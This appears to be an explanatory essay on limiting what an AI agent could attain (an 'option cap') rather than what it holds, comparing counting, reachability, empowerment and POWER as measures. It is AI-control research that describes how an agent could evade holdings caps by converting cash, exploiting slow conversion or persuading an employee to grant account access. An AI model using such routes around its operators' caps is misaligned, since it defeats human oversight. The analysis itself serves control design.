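# Capping what an AI agent could achieve instead of what it holds

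## Why a cap on holdings can fail, and what a cap on options would limit

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions on its own in pursuit of a goal. Operators often constrain an agent with a *holdings cap*, which limits how much it has of one or more named resources, such as money or computing power ("compute"). An *option cap* would instead limit what the agent could attain from its present situation, whatever it holds. A small example shows the weakness in holdings caps that motivates option caps.

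Suppose an agent will complete one of ten projects and then stop. Project 1 needs one unit of work, project 2 needs two, and so on up to ten. The agent can do each unit of work with one unit of its own compute or buy that work for one unit of cash. A rule caps its compute at 4 units. With 4 units of compute and no cash, the agent can complete any one of projects 1 to 4. If it also has 6 units of cash, it can complete any one of the ten. It still complies with the cap because it never holds more than 4 units of compute.

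### The convertibility objection

Convertibility means that one resource can be exchanged for another or used in its place. The general objection applies to any rule that caps some resources and leaves at least one uncapped. If the agent can turn the uncapped resource into the capped one, or into the results it wanted the capped one for, the cap limits those results only to the extent that the uncapped resource is scarce or hard to convert. Tightening the cap does not fix this, because even with a compute cap of zero, the agent can still buy project 10 with ten units of cash.

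Holdings caps are nevertheless common. The cloud provider AWS lists deploying agents without budget limits as a pattern to avoid, though its concern is expense. *Agent Contracts* (2026) puts resource and time limits into a formal contract for each agent, with conservation laws that keep budgets consistent when one agent delegates work to another. Limiting resources matters because, as *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues, any agent with goals needs resources to reach them, so whoever controls the resources has leverage over the agent. This argument doesn't assume that the agent fears or wants anything. The convertibility objection is compatible with it, but implies that controlling one resource gives less leverage than it seems to when the agent can use another instead.

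AI regulation already faces a version of this problem. Current rules apply according to how much compute a developer uses to train a model. The EU AI Act, for instance, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that the main threshold regimes do not mention the compute a model uses when it runs. These thresholds trigger duties and don't forbid anything, but they leave the same gap as a cap on holdings. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a developer could train a model below the threshold and then make it match models above the threshold by using more compute at deployment. The paper adds that many techniques for using extra compute at deployment reach a plateau, after which more compute doesn't help until researchers improve the technique.

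How far one resource can replace another is therefore a question of fact, and sometimes the answer is "not much". Canadian regulators restricted the number of salmon boats in British Columbia from 1969 and the tonnage of each boat from 1971. Dupont (1990), in *Input Controls in a Fishery*, used a 1982 survey to estimate how boats adjusted their other inputs to the tonnage they were allowed. On seine boats, which fish with encircling nets, 1% less tonnage went with about 0.4% more gear. On boats of the combined gillnet and troll type, less tonnage went with less labour, fuel and gear, so owners had no substitute for tonnage and the cap worked. Owners could substitute other inputs for tonnage on two of the fleet's four types of boat, and the other two types landed only 38% of the catch.

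The seine estimate is rough, since it rests on 21 boats and is significant only at the 10% level. Dupont also counts labour as a substitute, but the estimate for it cannot be distinguished from zero. Still, the pattern fits the objection, because the same cap in the same waters worked or failed depending on whether the boat had something else to use. Dupont therefore advises regulators to cap inputs that have few substitutes, or to stop capping inputs and put a quota or a tax on the fish.

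Capping all the resources together works in the ten-project example. A limit of 4 on compute plus cash keeps the agent to projects 1 to 4, because there are only two resources and they trade one for one. Outside the example, the rule-maker would need a complete list of resources and an exchange rate for each. The list is hard to complete because resources can include more than goods and money. *How to Count AIs* counts legal rights and permissions too, since an agent allowed through a gate can do things that an agent stuck outside it cannot. The exchange rates are no easier to set, because two widely convertible resources can convert by different routes and on different terms. *Compute As Money* (2025) observes that money converts into other things because people accept it, while compute converts because an AI system does work with it, and that money may not buy compute at all where a state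 restricts access.

The proposed reply to the objection drops the list of holdings and limits what the agent can attain, whatever form its holdings take. If 6 units of cash open projects 5 to 10, the cash is counted as access to those projects. Six units of compute, a favour owed by a supplier, or a password would also be counted by what they let the agent do.

### Describing resources by what they make possible

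*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a formal model that shows how to track an agent's resources and the actions they allow. The model was built for another purpose, to formalize the claim that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to gather resources. It divides the universe into regions, each of which is in some state. At every step, the agent has a set of resources and allocates some or all of them among the regions. The resources it allocates to a region determine which actions it can take there. Those actions change the region's state and use up, produce or preserve resources. A plan is feasible if, at each step, the agent has the resources that its next actions require. Halting counts as an action and requires no resources.

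A resource in this model has no price or natural unit, and matters only through the actions it makes available. If completing project *n* of the ten requires *n* units in any mix of compute and cash, an agent with 4 units of compute and 6 of cash has the same choice of projects as an agent with 10 units of compute alone. A rule about feasible plans treats the two agents alike, whereas a rule about compute could allow the first and stop the second.

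Benson-Tilsen and Soares also represent a technology as a resource that lets an agent replace some resources with others. In the example, the agent's access to a seller of work is such a resource, and without it the 6 units of cash give the agent no further options. The model therefore already accounts for conversion, as long as whoever writes the model includes it.

They also argue that "resources can only lead to more freedom of action". This is nearly true by construction in their model, because the agent can ignore a surplus by leaving it unallocated. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the condition more carefully. Let Π₁ be the plans open to an agent before it gains a resource and Π₂ the plans open to it afterwards. If Π₂ contains everything in Π₁, and the old plans keep their value and cost no more than before, then the best plan in Π₂ is at least as good as the best plan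 in Π₁, whatever the goal. But acquiring resources takes time, and other people may respond. An agent that needs a year to turn its cash into work does not have ten projects open to it this week.

### States, actions, goals and value

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model cannot represent that delay because it values a plan only by its final state. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use a model that can, the *Markov decision process* (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. In the example, one state is "4 compute, 6 cash, nothing completed". The action "complete project 8" always leads to the state "project 8 completed", where the agent stays.

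A goal enters as a *reward function*, R, a rule that gives each state a number. The goal of completing project 8 is the function that gives 1 to the state in which project 8 is complete and 0 to every other state. A *discount factor*, γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies reward once for each step of delay, so that later reward counts for less. The *optimal value* of a state is the most discounted reward that an agent starting there could expect for that goal:

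$$V^*_R(s,\gamma)=\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t)\ \middle|\ s_0=s,\ \pi\right]$$

Here s is the starting state, s<sub>t</sub> is the state after t steps, and π is a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each state). The maximum is over all policies.

With γ = 0.9, an agent that starts with 4 compute and 6 cash completes project 8 in one step and collects a reward of 1 at every step from then on. The optimal value of that starting state is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, which adds up to 9. With 4 compute and no cash, the agent cannot complete project 8, and the optimal value is 0. If buying work takes one extra step, the value with cash falls from 9 to 8.1, so the optimal value still includes what the agent could achieve by converting its cash, discounted for the delay.

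Turner and colleagues interpret optimal value as the agent's ability to achieve the goal R. Their measure of power, POWER, averages this value over many goals. An alternative measure, empowerment, uses information theory.

Using reward functions to represent goals is contested. In May 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post on the same theory, calling its picture of reward functions "cripplingly unrealistic" and the post "practically irrelevant to alignment". This is a serious objection to using the theory to predict what goals a trained system will have, but a weaker one to an option cap. The cap uses reward functions to test what the agent could achieve, such as whether it could complete project 8 from its current state, and the results don't depend on the agent having any of those goals.

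### What an agent holds, could attain, and does

The terms "resources", "power" and "impact" are easily confused, but a limit on one is not a limit on the others. The table compares three agents under two rules. The holdings cap limits an agent to 4 units of compute, and the option cap requires that no project beyond project 4 be within its reach. Agent C has more compute than the holdings cap permits, but its operator allows it to work only on projects 1 to 4 and it cannot get around that restriction, so it meets the option cap.

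| | Holds | Could complete | Does complete | Holdings cap | Option cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 4 compute | Projects 1 to 4 | Project 4 | Kept | Kept |
| Agent B | 4 compute, 6 cash | Projects 1 to 10 | Project 3 | Kept | Broken |
| Agent C | 6 compute | Projects 1 to 4 | Project 4 | Broken | Kept |

Agent B could do the most even though it does the least, so anyone who watched only its conduct would notice nothing unusual. A limit on conduct, like Dupont's quota on fish, suits cases where the regulator knows which result to count and can stop the boat when it has caught enough. An option cap is meant for cases where nobody can list the results in advance, or where stopping the agent after the fact would be too late. Its drawback is that it also restrains an agent that would never have used its options.

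Optimal value is what an agent could achieve if it found the best policy. A real agent may not notice that it can buy work, and would then achieve less than its optimal value.

### A cap on a level and a penalty on change

An option cap, as defined above, requires that the agent never be able to attain more than a stated amount. Much of the closest research does not limit this level. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), for example, describes attainable utility preservation, which rewards an agent for its task and penalises it for changing its ability to complete a range of other tasks. Attainable utility here means the optimal value of a state for one particular goal.

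A cap on the agent's options and a penalty for changing them can give different results in the example. If the agent starts with 4 compute and earns 6 cash, projects 5 to 10 come within reach, so it exceeds the cap and incurs the penalty. If it already has the cash at the start and keeps it, its options exceed the cap from the first moment, but they have not changed, so it incurs no penalty. If it then throws the cash away, it satisfies the cap but incurs the penalty. An agent with enough to gain from its task will accept the penalty, whereas a cap is supposed to hold however much the agent stands to gain.

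In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the post that first proposed the method, Turner claimed that it seemed to go a long way towards neutralising the drive to acquire resources. The post also quotes a standard for any such measure, which is that an advanced agent should find no clever strategy for evading it. A compute cap fails that standard if the agent has cash and someone to buy compute from. Whether an option cap does better depends on two questions about the measure it uses.

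The measure counts conversions only if the world model it is given includes them. If the model leaves out the purchase of work, the agent with 4 compute and 6 cash appears able to complete only four projects, and it passes a cap that it should fail.

Someone has to choose the goals that the measure averages over, though some situations can be ranked without them. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defines one situation as giving more power than another when it offers every prospect the other offers and some besides. By that definition, being able to complete all ten projects gives more power than being able to complete only the first four, whatever the goals. But he also notes that real choices rarely meet this condition, because most of them close some possibilities while opening others. An agent that can complete only projects 1 to 4 and an agent that can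 complete only projects 8 and 9 cannot be ranked until somebody says how much each project matters. Even when the ranking is clear, the choice of goals can undo the cap. If the list contains only projects 1 to 4, the 6 units of cash add nothing to the reading, and an agent that can complete all ten projects scores the same as one that can complete only those four.

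## Choosing a measure of what an agent can attain

An option cap needs a number for how much an agent can attain. Researchers have proposed several, including a count of reachable outcomes, the average reachability of states, empowerment and POWER. The ten-project example is small enough that we can calculate all four, both for the agent with only 4 units of compute and for the agent that also has 6 units of cash. Unless stated otherwise, the agent picks a project, completes it in one step and stays in the resulting state permanently.

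### Counting outcomes

The simplest measure is the number of outcomes within the agent's reach:

$$N(s)=|A(s)|$$

Here A(s) is the set of outcomes the agent can reach from state s. The count is 4 for the agent without cash and 10 for the agent with cash.

Counting looks crude, but a theorem in welfare economics shows that it is hard to avoid. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked when one set of options offers a person more freedom than another. Their theorem, which van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, restates, rests on three axioms:

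- Any two sets with a single option each offer equal freedom, since neither offers a choice.
- A set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they rank.

The only consistent ranking that satisfies all three axioms is the ranking by number of options. With four projects, for example, the first axiom makes {1} equal to {3}, and adding project 2 to both makes {1, 2} equal to {2, 3}. Similarly, {2} equals {4}, and adding project 3 to both makes {2, 3} equal to {3, 4}. So {1, 2} equals {3, 4}, and further swaps make any two sets of the same size equal. Larger sets rank higher because {1, 2} ranks above {1}, so {1, 2, 3} ranks above {1, 3}, and so on.

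Pattanaik and Xu call counting a "naive principle" in their abstract, and according to van Hees they saw the theorem as a sort of impossibility result, which meant that at least one axiom had to be rejected. In their example, a train alone and a blue car alone offer equal freedom, so adding a red car to each should leave them equal. But a choice between a train and a red car seems to offer more freedom than a choice between a blue car and a red one. They blamed the third axiom, which does not account for how similar the options are.

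An option cap's reading therefore depends on how finely someone divides the outcomes. Suppose the model records what the agent has left after finishing, so that completing project 3 with compute and completing it with cash are different outcomes. The agent with 4 units of compute and 6 of cash then has 34 outcomes within reach instead of 10, while an agent with 10 units of compute has the same choice of projects but only 10 outcomes. The count then depends on the form of the agent's holdings, which an option cap was meant to ignore.

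A natural repair is to give a new option more weight the more it differs from the options already there. Van Hees shows that this can produce contradictions. Let the distance between two projects be the difference in the work they need, and the distance from a project to a set be its distance from the nearest project in the set. Start with {1} and {4}, which are equal by the first axiom. Project 3 is further from project 1 than from project 4, so {1, 3} ranks above {3, 4}. Project 2 is equally far from both sets, so adding it keeps the order, and {1, 2, 3} ranks above {2, 3, 4}. But adding project 2 first and project 3 second gives the reverse order by the same reasoning. Van Hees tries several other ways of measuring distance to a set, and each also leads to an impossibility result.

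Sometimes it isn't clear which options belong in the set. *Ranking Sets of Objects*, a survey of this literature, describes an economy with two consumers in which each appears able to buy anything within budget. But if one tries to buy a different bundle, prices may change and make that bundle unaffordable. An agent buying work from a small supplier could face the same problem. An MDP handles this by including other people's responses in its transition probabilities, but whoever estimates those probabilities then has to work out what the responses would be.

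### Reachability of states

A count also leaves out how long an outcome takes and how likely the agent is to get there. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, include both. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

$$R(x;y)=\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where N<sub>π</sub>(x; y) is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γ<sub>r</sub> is a discount factor, which may equal 1. With γ<sub>r</sub> = 1, reachability is the highest probability with which the agent can ever get to y.

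In the example, the agent's reading is the average reachability of the ten states in which a project is complete. With γ<sub>r</sub> = 0.9, each project within one step has a reachability of 0.9, so the average is 0.36 without cash and 0.90 with it. If buying work takes an extra step, the average with cash drops to about 0.85. With γ<sub>r</sub> = 1 and a supplier who has an even chance of refusing the agent altogether, the average with cash is 0.7. Counting reachable projects instead would mean classing projects 5 to 10 as either reachable or not.

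Krakovna and colleagues did not propose this average as a limit on an agent. They wanted to penalise side effects, and their measure, relative reachability, compares the agent's current state s with a baseline state s′, such as the one that would have followed from doing nothing:

$$d_{RR}(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big)$$

An earlier measure tested only whether the agent could still return to the baseline state, so it gave the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. The relative reachability penalty grows with the number of states the agent can no longer reach.

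Relative reachability counts only losses, however. Suppose the baseline is an agent without cash, and the agent then acquires 6 units. Averaged over the ten finished projects with γ<sub>r</sub> = 0.9, relative reachability is 0, although six more projects are now reachable. If the agent instead starts with the cash and loses it, relative reachability is 0.54. An option cap would have to limit average reachability itself, or reverse the subtraction so that gains count.

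The exact calculation requires knowing how reachable every state is from every other. Krakovna and colleagues say this is not tractable in anything more complex than a gridworld (a small test environment laid out in squares). They suggest using a set of representative states and giving more weight to the states people care about. Both would make the measure more practical, but someone would have to decide which states are representative and how much each matters.

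### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 to describe what an organism or robot might seek when it has no particular task. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain the idea with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own even with no bottle to open, because it keeps an option available. They present the measure as universal, since the same formula applies to money in a bank account, social status among chimpanzees and the sugar around a bacterium. This makes it attractive for an option cap, which has to treat very different holdings alike.

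The formula comes from information theory. It treats the agent's actions as a message and the later state of the world as what arrives at the other end:

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s)=\max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,S_n\mid s)$$

S<sub>n</sub> is the state after n steps. I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about that state. The maximum, taken over every way of choosing the actions at random, is the capacity of the channel from actions to states.

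In a deterministic world, an agent's actions determine the later state, so the information they carry about that state equals the uncertainty about it before the actions are known. That uncertainty is greatest when every reachable state is equally likely, and it then equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable reachable states. Empowerment is 2 bits for the agent without cash and 3.3 bits for the agent with it. Without chance, empowerment ranks agents exactly as counting does, and it has the same problem of depending on how finely one divides the outcomes. Recording leftover holdings, for example, would raise the empowerment of the agent with cash from 3.3 bits to 5.1.

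When outcomes depend partly on chance, empowerment measures how much control the agent has over them, which a count of possible outcomes does not. Suppose the supplier mixes up every order, so that an attempt at any of projects 5 to 10 produces one of those six at random. All ten outcomes are still possible, but the agent can choose only between projects 1 to 4 and a random draw from the other six. It has five distinct choices, so its empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> 5, or 2.3 bits.

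The measure also depends on which features of the later state count. In its original form, these are whatever the agent's own sensors detect. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) describes a robot that can push a box but cannot sense where the box is, so pushing it adds nothing to the robot's empowerment. That makes sense in a theory of motivation, but in a cap it would be a loophole, because an agent with poor sensors could do a great deal and still score low. The rule-maker can choose the features instead. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a mathematical "sensor" that selects the relevant parts of the state. If the sensor in the example shows only whether the finished project was above or below 5.5, the agent without cash has 0 bits and the agent with cash has 1.

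One objection to empowerment is that it depends on how the modeller encodes the agent's actions. The size of each action matters, although listing the same action under two names makes no difference, because the second name adds no new effect. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an upper bound on empowerment of T log<sub>2</sub> |A| bits, where T is the number of steps and |A| the number of available actions. Suppose that after a compulsory first unit of work, the agent decides at each step whether to stop or do one more unit. With two actions, one step can give at most 1 bit. After three steps, each of the two agents could be in any of four states, so both have 2 bits and any cap would either allow both or exclude both. The agent with cash reaches 3.3 bits only after nine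 steps.

A longer horizon fixes this example, but someone still has to choose its length. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) makes empowerment depend on a horizon and a "resolution convention", a rule for how finely to distinguish states. Empowerment is also hard to calculate. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) calls channel capacity "notoriously expensive to compute".

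The harder problem for a cap is that empowerment fully counts options nobody could want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare two ways a robot could assist a person who has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. In the first, the person controls only a board of seven switches. They can flip one switch or leave them all alone, which gives eight choices, or 3 bits, per step. Empowerment over the three steps is therefore 9 bits, even though the person cannot attain any of the four goals. In the second, the switches do nothing and the person can attain whichever goal they have, but empowerment is only 3.7 bits.

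They were concerned with assistants that try to give people more power, but the same numbers also show a problem with capping an agent. A limit of 5 bits would forbid the useless switches and allow all four goals. The rule-maker could choose a sensor that ignores the switches, but would then have to decide which outcomes matter, and much of the reason for using empowerment was to avoid that decision.

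### Average optimal value and POWER

Counting also involves such a decision, though it is hidden. *Ranking Sets of Objects* reports a theorem about rankings in which extra options never reduce freedom, and in which an option that adds freedom to a set also adds freedom to any smaller set within it. With finitely many options, any such ranking can be represented by a collection of possible preferences, where extra options add nothing exactly when, for each preference in the collection, the set already contains something at least as good. Counting meets both conditions, and every new option raises the count, so for each option the collection must include a preference that ranks it above all the others.

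The measures that Turner and colleagues use make the goals explicit. They start with average optimal value, which is the optimal value of a state averaged over a goal distribution 𝒟, the set of goals with a weight for each:

$$V^*_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)\right]$$

This has two defects as a measure of power. It includes the reward of the state the agent is already in, which the agent receives whatever it does next. It also grows without limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1. If rewards average 0.5, an agent stuck for good in one state has an average optimal value of 5 with γ = 0.9 and 500 with γ = 0.999, although it has no choices in either case. POWER corrects both defects:

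$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Subtracting R(s) leaves only future reward. The discount weights on future steps are γ, γ<sup>2</sup> and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Dividing the remaining total by that sum gives a weighted average reward per step. The stuck agent now has a POWER of 0.5 at every discount factor.

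To calculate POWER for the example, suppose each goal gives every state its own reward, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent with n lasting outcomes one step away goes to the one with the highest reward and stays there, so its POWER is the expected maximum of n draws. All n draws fall below x with probability x<sup>n</sup>, which gives

$$\text{POWER}=\int_0^1 (1-x^n)\,dx=\frac{n}{n+1}$$

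Turner and colleagues give the first two values, 1/2 for one option and 2/3 for two. The formula extends the series to the ten-project example and beyond.

| Lasting outcomes one step away | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.80 |
| 10 | 3.3 bits | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 10 bits | 0.999 |

This version of POWER flattens at the top, so a cap set there barely separates a large set of options from an enormous one. Going from 4 outcomes to 10 raises POWER by 0.11, while going from 10 to 1,000 raises it by only 0.09. With a cap of 0.99, an agent with 1,000 outcomes would pass if its POWER were underestimated by just 0.01. With a cap of 0.80, an agent with five outcomes, and so a POWER of 0.83, would still exceed the cap despite the same error. Turner and colleagues did not design POWER as a cap, and these implications for one are inferred from the arithmetic.

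The flattening is correct, because the best of ten random rewards already averages 0.91 and more outcomes can add little. This is true even though, for 99% of goals drawn this way, the best of the 1,000 outcomes is among the 990 that the agent with ten can't reach. Converting POWER back to n, which equals POWER divided by (1 − POWER), would spread the readings out but also magnify any error in the estimate. The flattening also depends on the goal distribution. If each goal rewards just one of the 1,000 outcomes, picked at random, POWER is n/1,000 and rises in a straight line.

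### Where empowerment and POWER disagree

In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe environments in which they think empowerment gives the wrong answer. In one, empowerment after n steps depends on whether n is even or odd, so it never settles as n grows, while POWER does settle as the discount factor γ approaches 1. They also object that the choice of n is arbitrary and ignores the agent's discount factor. This objection is weaker for a cap, which has to hold whatever the agent's goals and patience turn out to be. The rule-maker therefore has to choose γ for POWER much as they would choose n for empowerment.

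Empowerment and POWER differ more seriously in another pair of environments. Suppose an agent picks one of two suppliers in its first step and finishes one of two projects in its second. In the first version, each supplier offers a single, different project, so choosing the supplier settles the project. In the second version, both suppliers offer both projects. Empowerment is 1 bit after one step and after two steps in both versions, because the agent could be in either of two states each time. But the second version is the only one where the agent can always have both the supplier and the project it prefers. With independent uniform rewards and γ = 0.5, POWER is 0.62 in the first version and 0.67 in the second.

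Turner and colleagues accept that a different form of empowerment could handle such cases, perhaps one that measures how much the actions determine the whole sequence of states. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use such a version, which gives 1 bit for the first arrangement and 2 bits for the second. But it also gave 9 bits to the board of useless switches, so it doesn't solve that problem.

The two approaches also diverge in random environments. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 one-step environments with 50 states each, in which a person chose among eight actions and any of five outcomes could be the goal. They ranked the states by empowerment and by a score that rises with the person's average chance of attaining each goal. The rank correlation averaged 0.58, where 1 means identical order. The environments contained no useless options, so the comparison probably overstates how closely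 the two measures agree. For a cap, empowerment's problem with useless options seems worse than the flattening of POWER, because a rule-maker can reduce the flattening by choosing other goals, whereas empowerment doesn't take goals into account.

POWER also has an odd result, which Turner and colleagues point out. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say that a person buying a ticket has the power to win. Likewise, every account's password is some sequence of keystrokes. If the model includes typing that sequence as an available action, all four measures count what the account makes possible, even for an agent that doesn't know the password.

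All four measures also need a model of where each action leads. The table lists what each measure uses from that model and what else the rule-maker has to supply.

| Measure | Taken from the model of the world | Chosen by the rule-maker |
|---|---|---|
| Count of outcomes | Which outcomes the agent can reach | What counts as one outcome |
| Average reachability | The probability of each move from state to state | Which states to include and their weights; a discount factor; a baseline, if the measure is relative |
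| Empowerment | The probability of each later state after each sequence of actions | The list of actions and the length of a step; a horizon; which features of the later state count |
| POWER | The probability of each move from state to state | A goal distribution; a discount factor |

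## Checking that conversions between resources are counted

An option cap avoids the convertibility objection only if the agent's measured score stays about the same whichever form its holdings take. One such measure is POWER, the average over many goals of what an agent could attain. Turner and colleagues prove a result about POWER that settles the easiest case, in which two resources can be exchanged freely and instantly.

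### Free exchange in one step

Because a state in an MDP includes what the agent holds, exchanging cash for compute is a move from one state to another. Let s be the state in which the agent has 10 units of compute, and s′ the state in which it has 10 units of cash instead. Suppose the agent can move from either state to the other in one step with certainty. If every reward lies between b and c, then

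$$\big|\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)-\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s',\gamma)\big|\le (c-b)(1-\gamma)$$

With rewards from 0 to 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, the two readings differ by at most 0.01 for every goal distribution 𝒟, so nobody can push the gap past 0.01 by choosing the goals cleverly. The bound also includes no exchange rate between resources, so the rule-maker doesn't have to decide how much compute a unit of cash is worth.

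The proof rests on a simple observation. An agent with cash can spend its first step buying compute and then do whatever it would have done with compute from the start, so it loses at most one step. Turner and colleagues put this into a lemma, which in this case gives

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s',\gamma)\ \ge\ (1-\gamma)\,b+\gamma\,\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)$$

The first step has weight 1 − γ, and b is the lowest reward it can bring. Rearranging shows that POWER at s exceeds POWER at s′ by at most (1 − γ)(POWER(s) − b). POWER is never more than c, so the bound follows. The same argument works with the two states swapped.

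The average difference could still be small if compute were much better for half the goals and cash much better for the other half. Turner rules this out in his thesis by averaging the absolute gap in optimal value across goals. This average is at most c − b, one step's worth of reward. At γ = 0.99, optimal values can in principle differ by up to 100 times as much.

Whether the bound is tight enough for a cap depends on γ. With independent uniform rewards, having ten projects within reach instead of four makes a difference of 0.11. A gap of 0.01 is small by comparison, but at γ = 0.9 the bound is 0.1, nearly as large as the difference the cap is supposed to detect.

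The bound shows only that the two readings are close. Both could be too low if the goal distribution leaves out projects 5 to 10.

### Slow exchange

Few exchanges take a single step. The one-step argument extends to an exchange that takes k steps, and the extension here is derived from the argument above, not quoted from Turner and colleagues. It is easiest to follow with optimal value multiplied by 1 − γ, which turns a total into a weighted average reward per step. An agent at s′ spends k steps making the exchange, receives at least b in each of them, and then acts as it would have from s:

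$$(1-\gamma)V^*_R(s',\gamma)\ \ge\ (1-\gamma^k)\,b+\gamma^k(1-\gamma)V^*_R(s,\gamma)$$

For each goal, the average reward from s is at most c, so the agent at s′ falls short of it by at most (c − b)(1 − γ<sup>k</sup>). Applying the lemma k times gives the same bound for POWER.

The bound describes the worst case. For a typical case, suppose an agent has 10 units of cash and can do nothing with them except order compute, which arrives after k steps. It can then complete any of the ten projects. Turner shows that when an agent has no choices during a delay, its POWER is a weighted average of the expected reward while it waits and its POWER afterwards. With independent uniform rewards, this gives

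$$\text{POWER}=(1-\gamma^k)\times\tfrac12+\gamma^k\times\tfrac{10}{11}$$

The table uses γ = 0.99 and rewards from 0 to 1. An agent that already has the compute has a POWER of 0.909.

| Steps until the compute arrives | Largest possible gap | POWER of the agent with cash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.905 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.870 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.650 |

An agent that can complete only four projects but can start immediately has a POWER of 0.80. The agent waiting 100 steps gets a lower reading, even though it will be able to complete all ten. Under a cap of 0.80, the waiting agent passes if delivery takes 31 steps or more. If the operator checks the cap only when deploying the agent, slow conversion avoids the cap. If the operator checks at every step, the reading rises as delivery approaches and exceeds 0.80 with 30 steps to go, so the discount factor determines how much warning the operator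 gets.

Raising γ gives more warning. At γ = 0.999, the agent waiting 100 steps has a POWER of 0.87. But setting γ to 1 would make the cap useless. Turner proves that if every state can eventually reach every other, then all states have the same POWER at γ = 1. An agent that could slowly earn its way from 4 units of compute to 10, and could also go back, would get the same reading with either amount. This is correct in the sense that earning is also a conversion, which the measure counts in full. But an agent that has 10 units today is very different for an operator from one that might have them in ten years, because the operator can do a lot about the second agent in the meantime.

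A related result covers worlds with irreversible moves. If the agent can get from one state to another with certainty, then at γ = 1 the second state has no more POWER than the first. In a model without chance, the reading therefore never rises. An agent that starts under the cap stays under it whatever it acquires, because the starting reading already included everything it could acquire.

Average reachability also falls as delays grow. Empowerment leaves out anything the agent can reach only after the horizon, so options that depend on a supplier may not be counted if the delivery is one step late.

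### One-way, uncertain and lossy exchange

If the agent can buy compute but can't sell it, the two-way result doesn't apply, but one direction of it still holds. An agent with cash can buy compute and continue from there, so its reading can't be far below that of an agent with compute. Its reading can be far above, because cash might also buy things that compute can't.

This is the half a cap needs, because it sets a minimum on the measured POWER of an agent that holds something it can turn into compute. No comparable guarantee holds in the other direction, nor should one. Completing a project is also a one-way exchange, in which the agent gives up holdings for a result. An agent that has completed project 8 and must stay there has a POWER of 0.5, compared with 0.91 before it chose, and the lower value is correct because the agent has fewer options.

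The same argument covers uncertain exchanges. If the number of steps N is random, the expected value of γ<sup>N</sup> replaces γ<sup>k</sup>, with γ<sup>N</sup> counted as 0 when the exchange never happens. This expected value is the reachability that Krakovna and colleagues define, with γ as the discount factor. A single unreliable supplier makes little difference if the agent can keep trying or can try someone else. Suppose a supplier accepts half of all orders and the agent can reorder at every step. At γ = 0.99, the reading for the agent with cash is at most 0.02 below the reading for the agent with compute. If a first refusal is final, the bound rises to about 0.5.

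When there are fees or a poor exchange rate, the agent with cash should be compared with the state it could reach after converting. Suppose 10 units of cash buy only 8 units of compute. The floor for the agent with cash then comes from the state with 8 units of compute, which has eight projects within reach and a POWER of 0.89. If the agent can only buy compute, and delivery takes one step, its own reading is 0.885. If fees took 6 of the 10 units, it would end up with 4 units of compute and a reading just under 0.80. The cap would rightly allow this, because the agent could complete only projects 1 to 4. A limit of 4 on compute plus cash would have stopped the agent, because that limit counts the cash at face value.

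The rule itself doesn't require prices, but building the model does. Whoever builds it has to know whether the action "buy compute" turns 10 units of cash into 10 units of compute, 8, or 4.

### Conversions missing from the model

In the bounds, an agent "can reach" a state if it can do so in the model. If the model has no action for buying compute, the agent with cash can't reach the state with compute, and the result doesn't establish how the readings in the two states compare.

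If the rest of the model is right, leaving out a real action can make the reading too low but never too high. An agent can ignore an extra action just as it can ignore a surplus resource, so adding an action to the model never lowers the optimal value for any goal.

A designer could easily leave three actions out of the model. An agent might pay a contractor to do work that the designer assumed it would do itself. It might borrow money, so it could complete project 10 with no cash of its own. Or it might persuade an employee to run a job on its behalf, which uses up nothing that a list of holdings would include. Leaving out an action also leaves out whatever it makes possible. If the employee's account gives access to a data centre, a model without the persuasion doesn't count what the agent could do there, even if it describes those actions in detail. Once the model includes an action for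 getting into the account, it counts everything that follows without further work.

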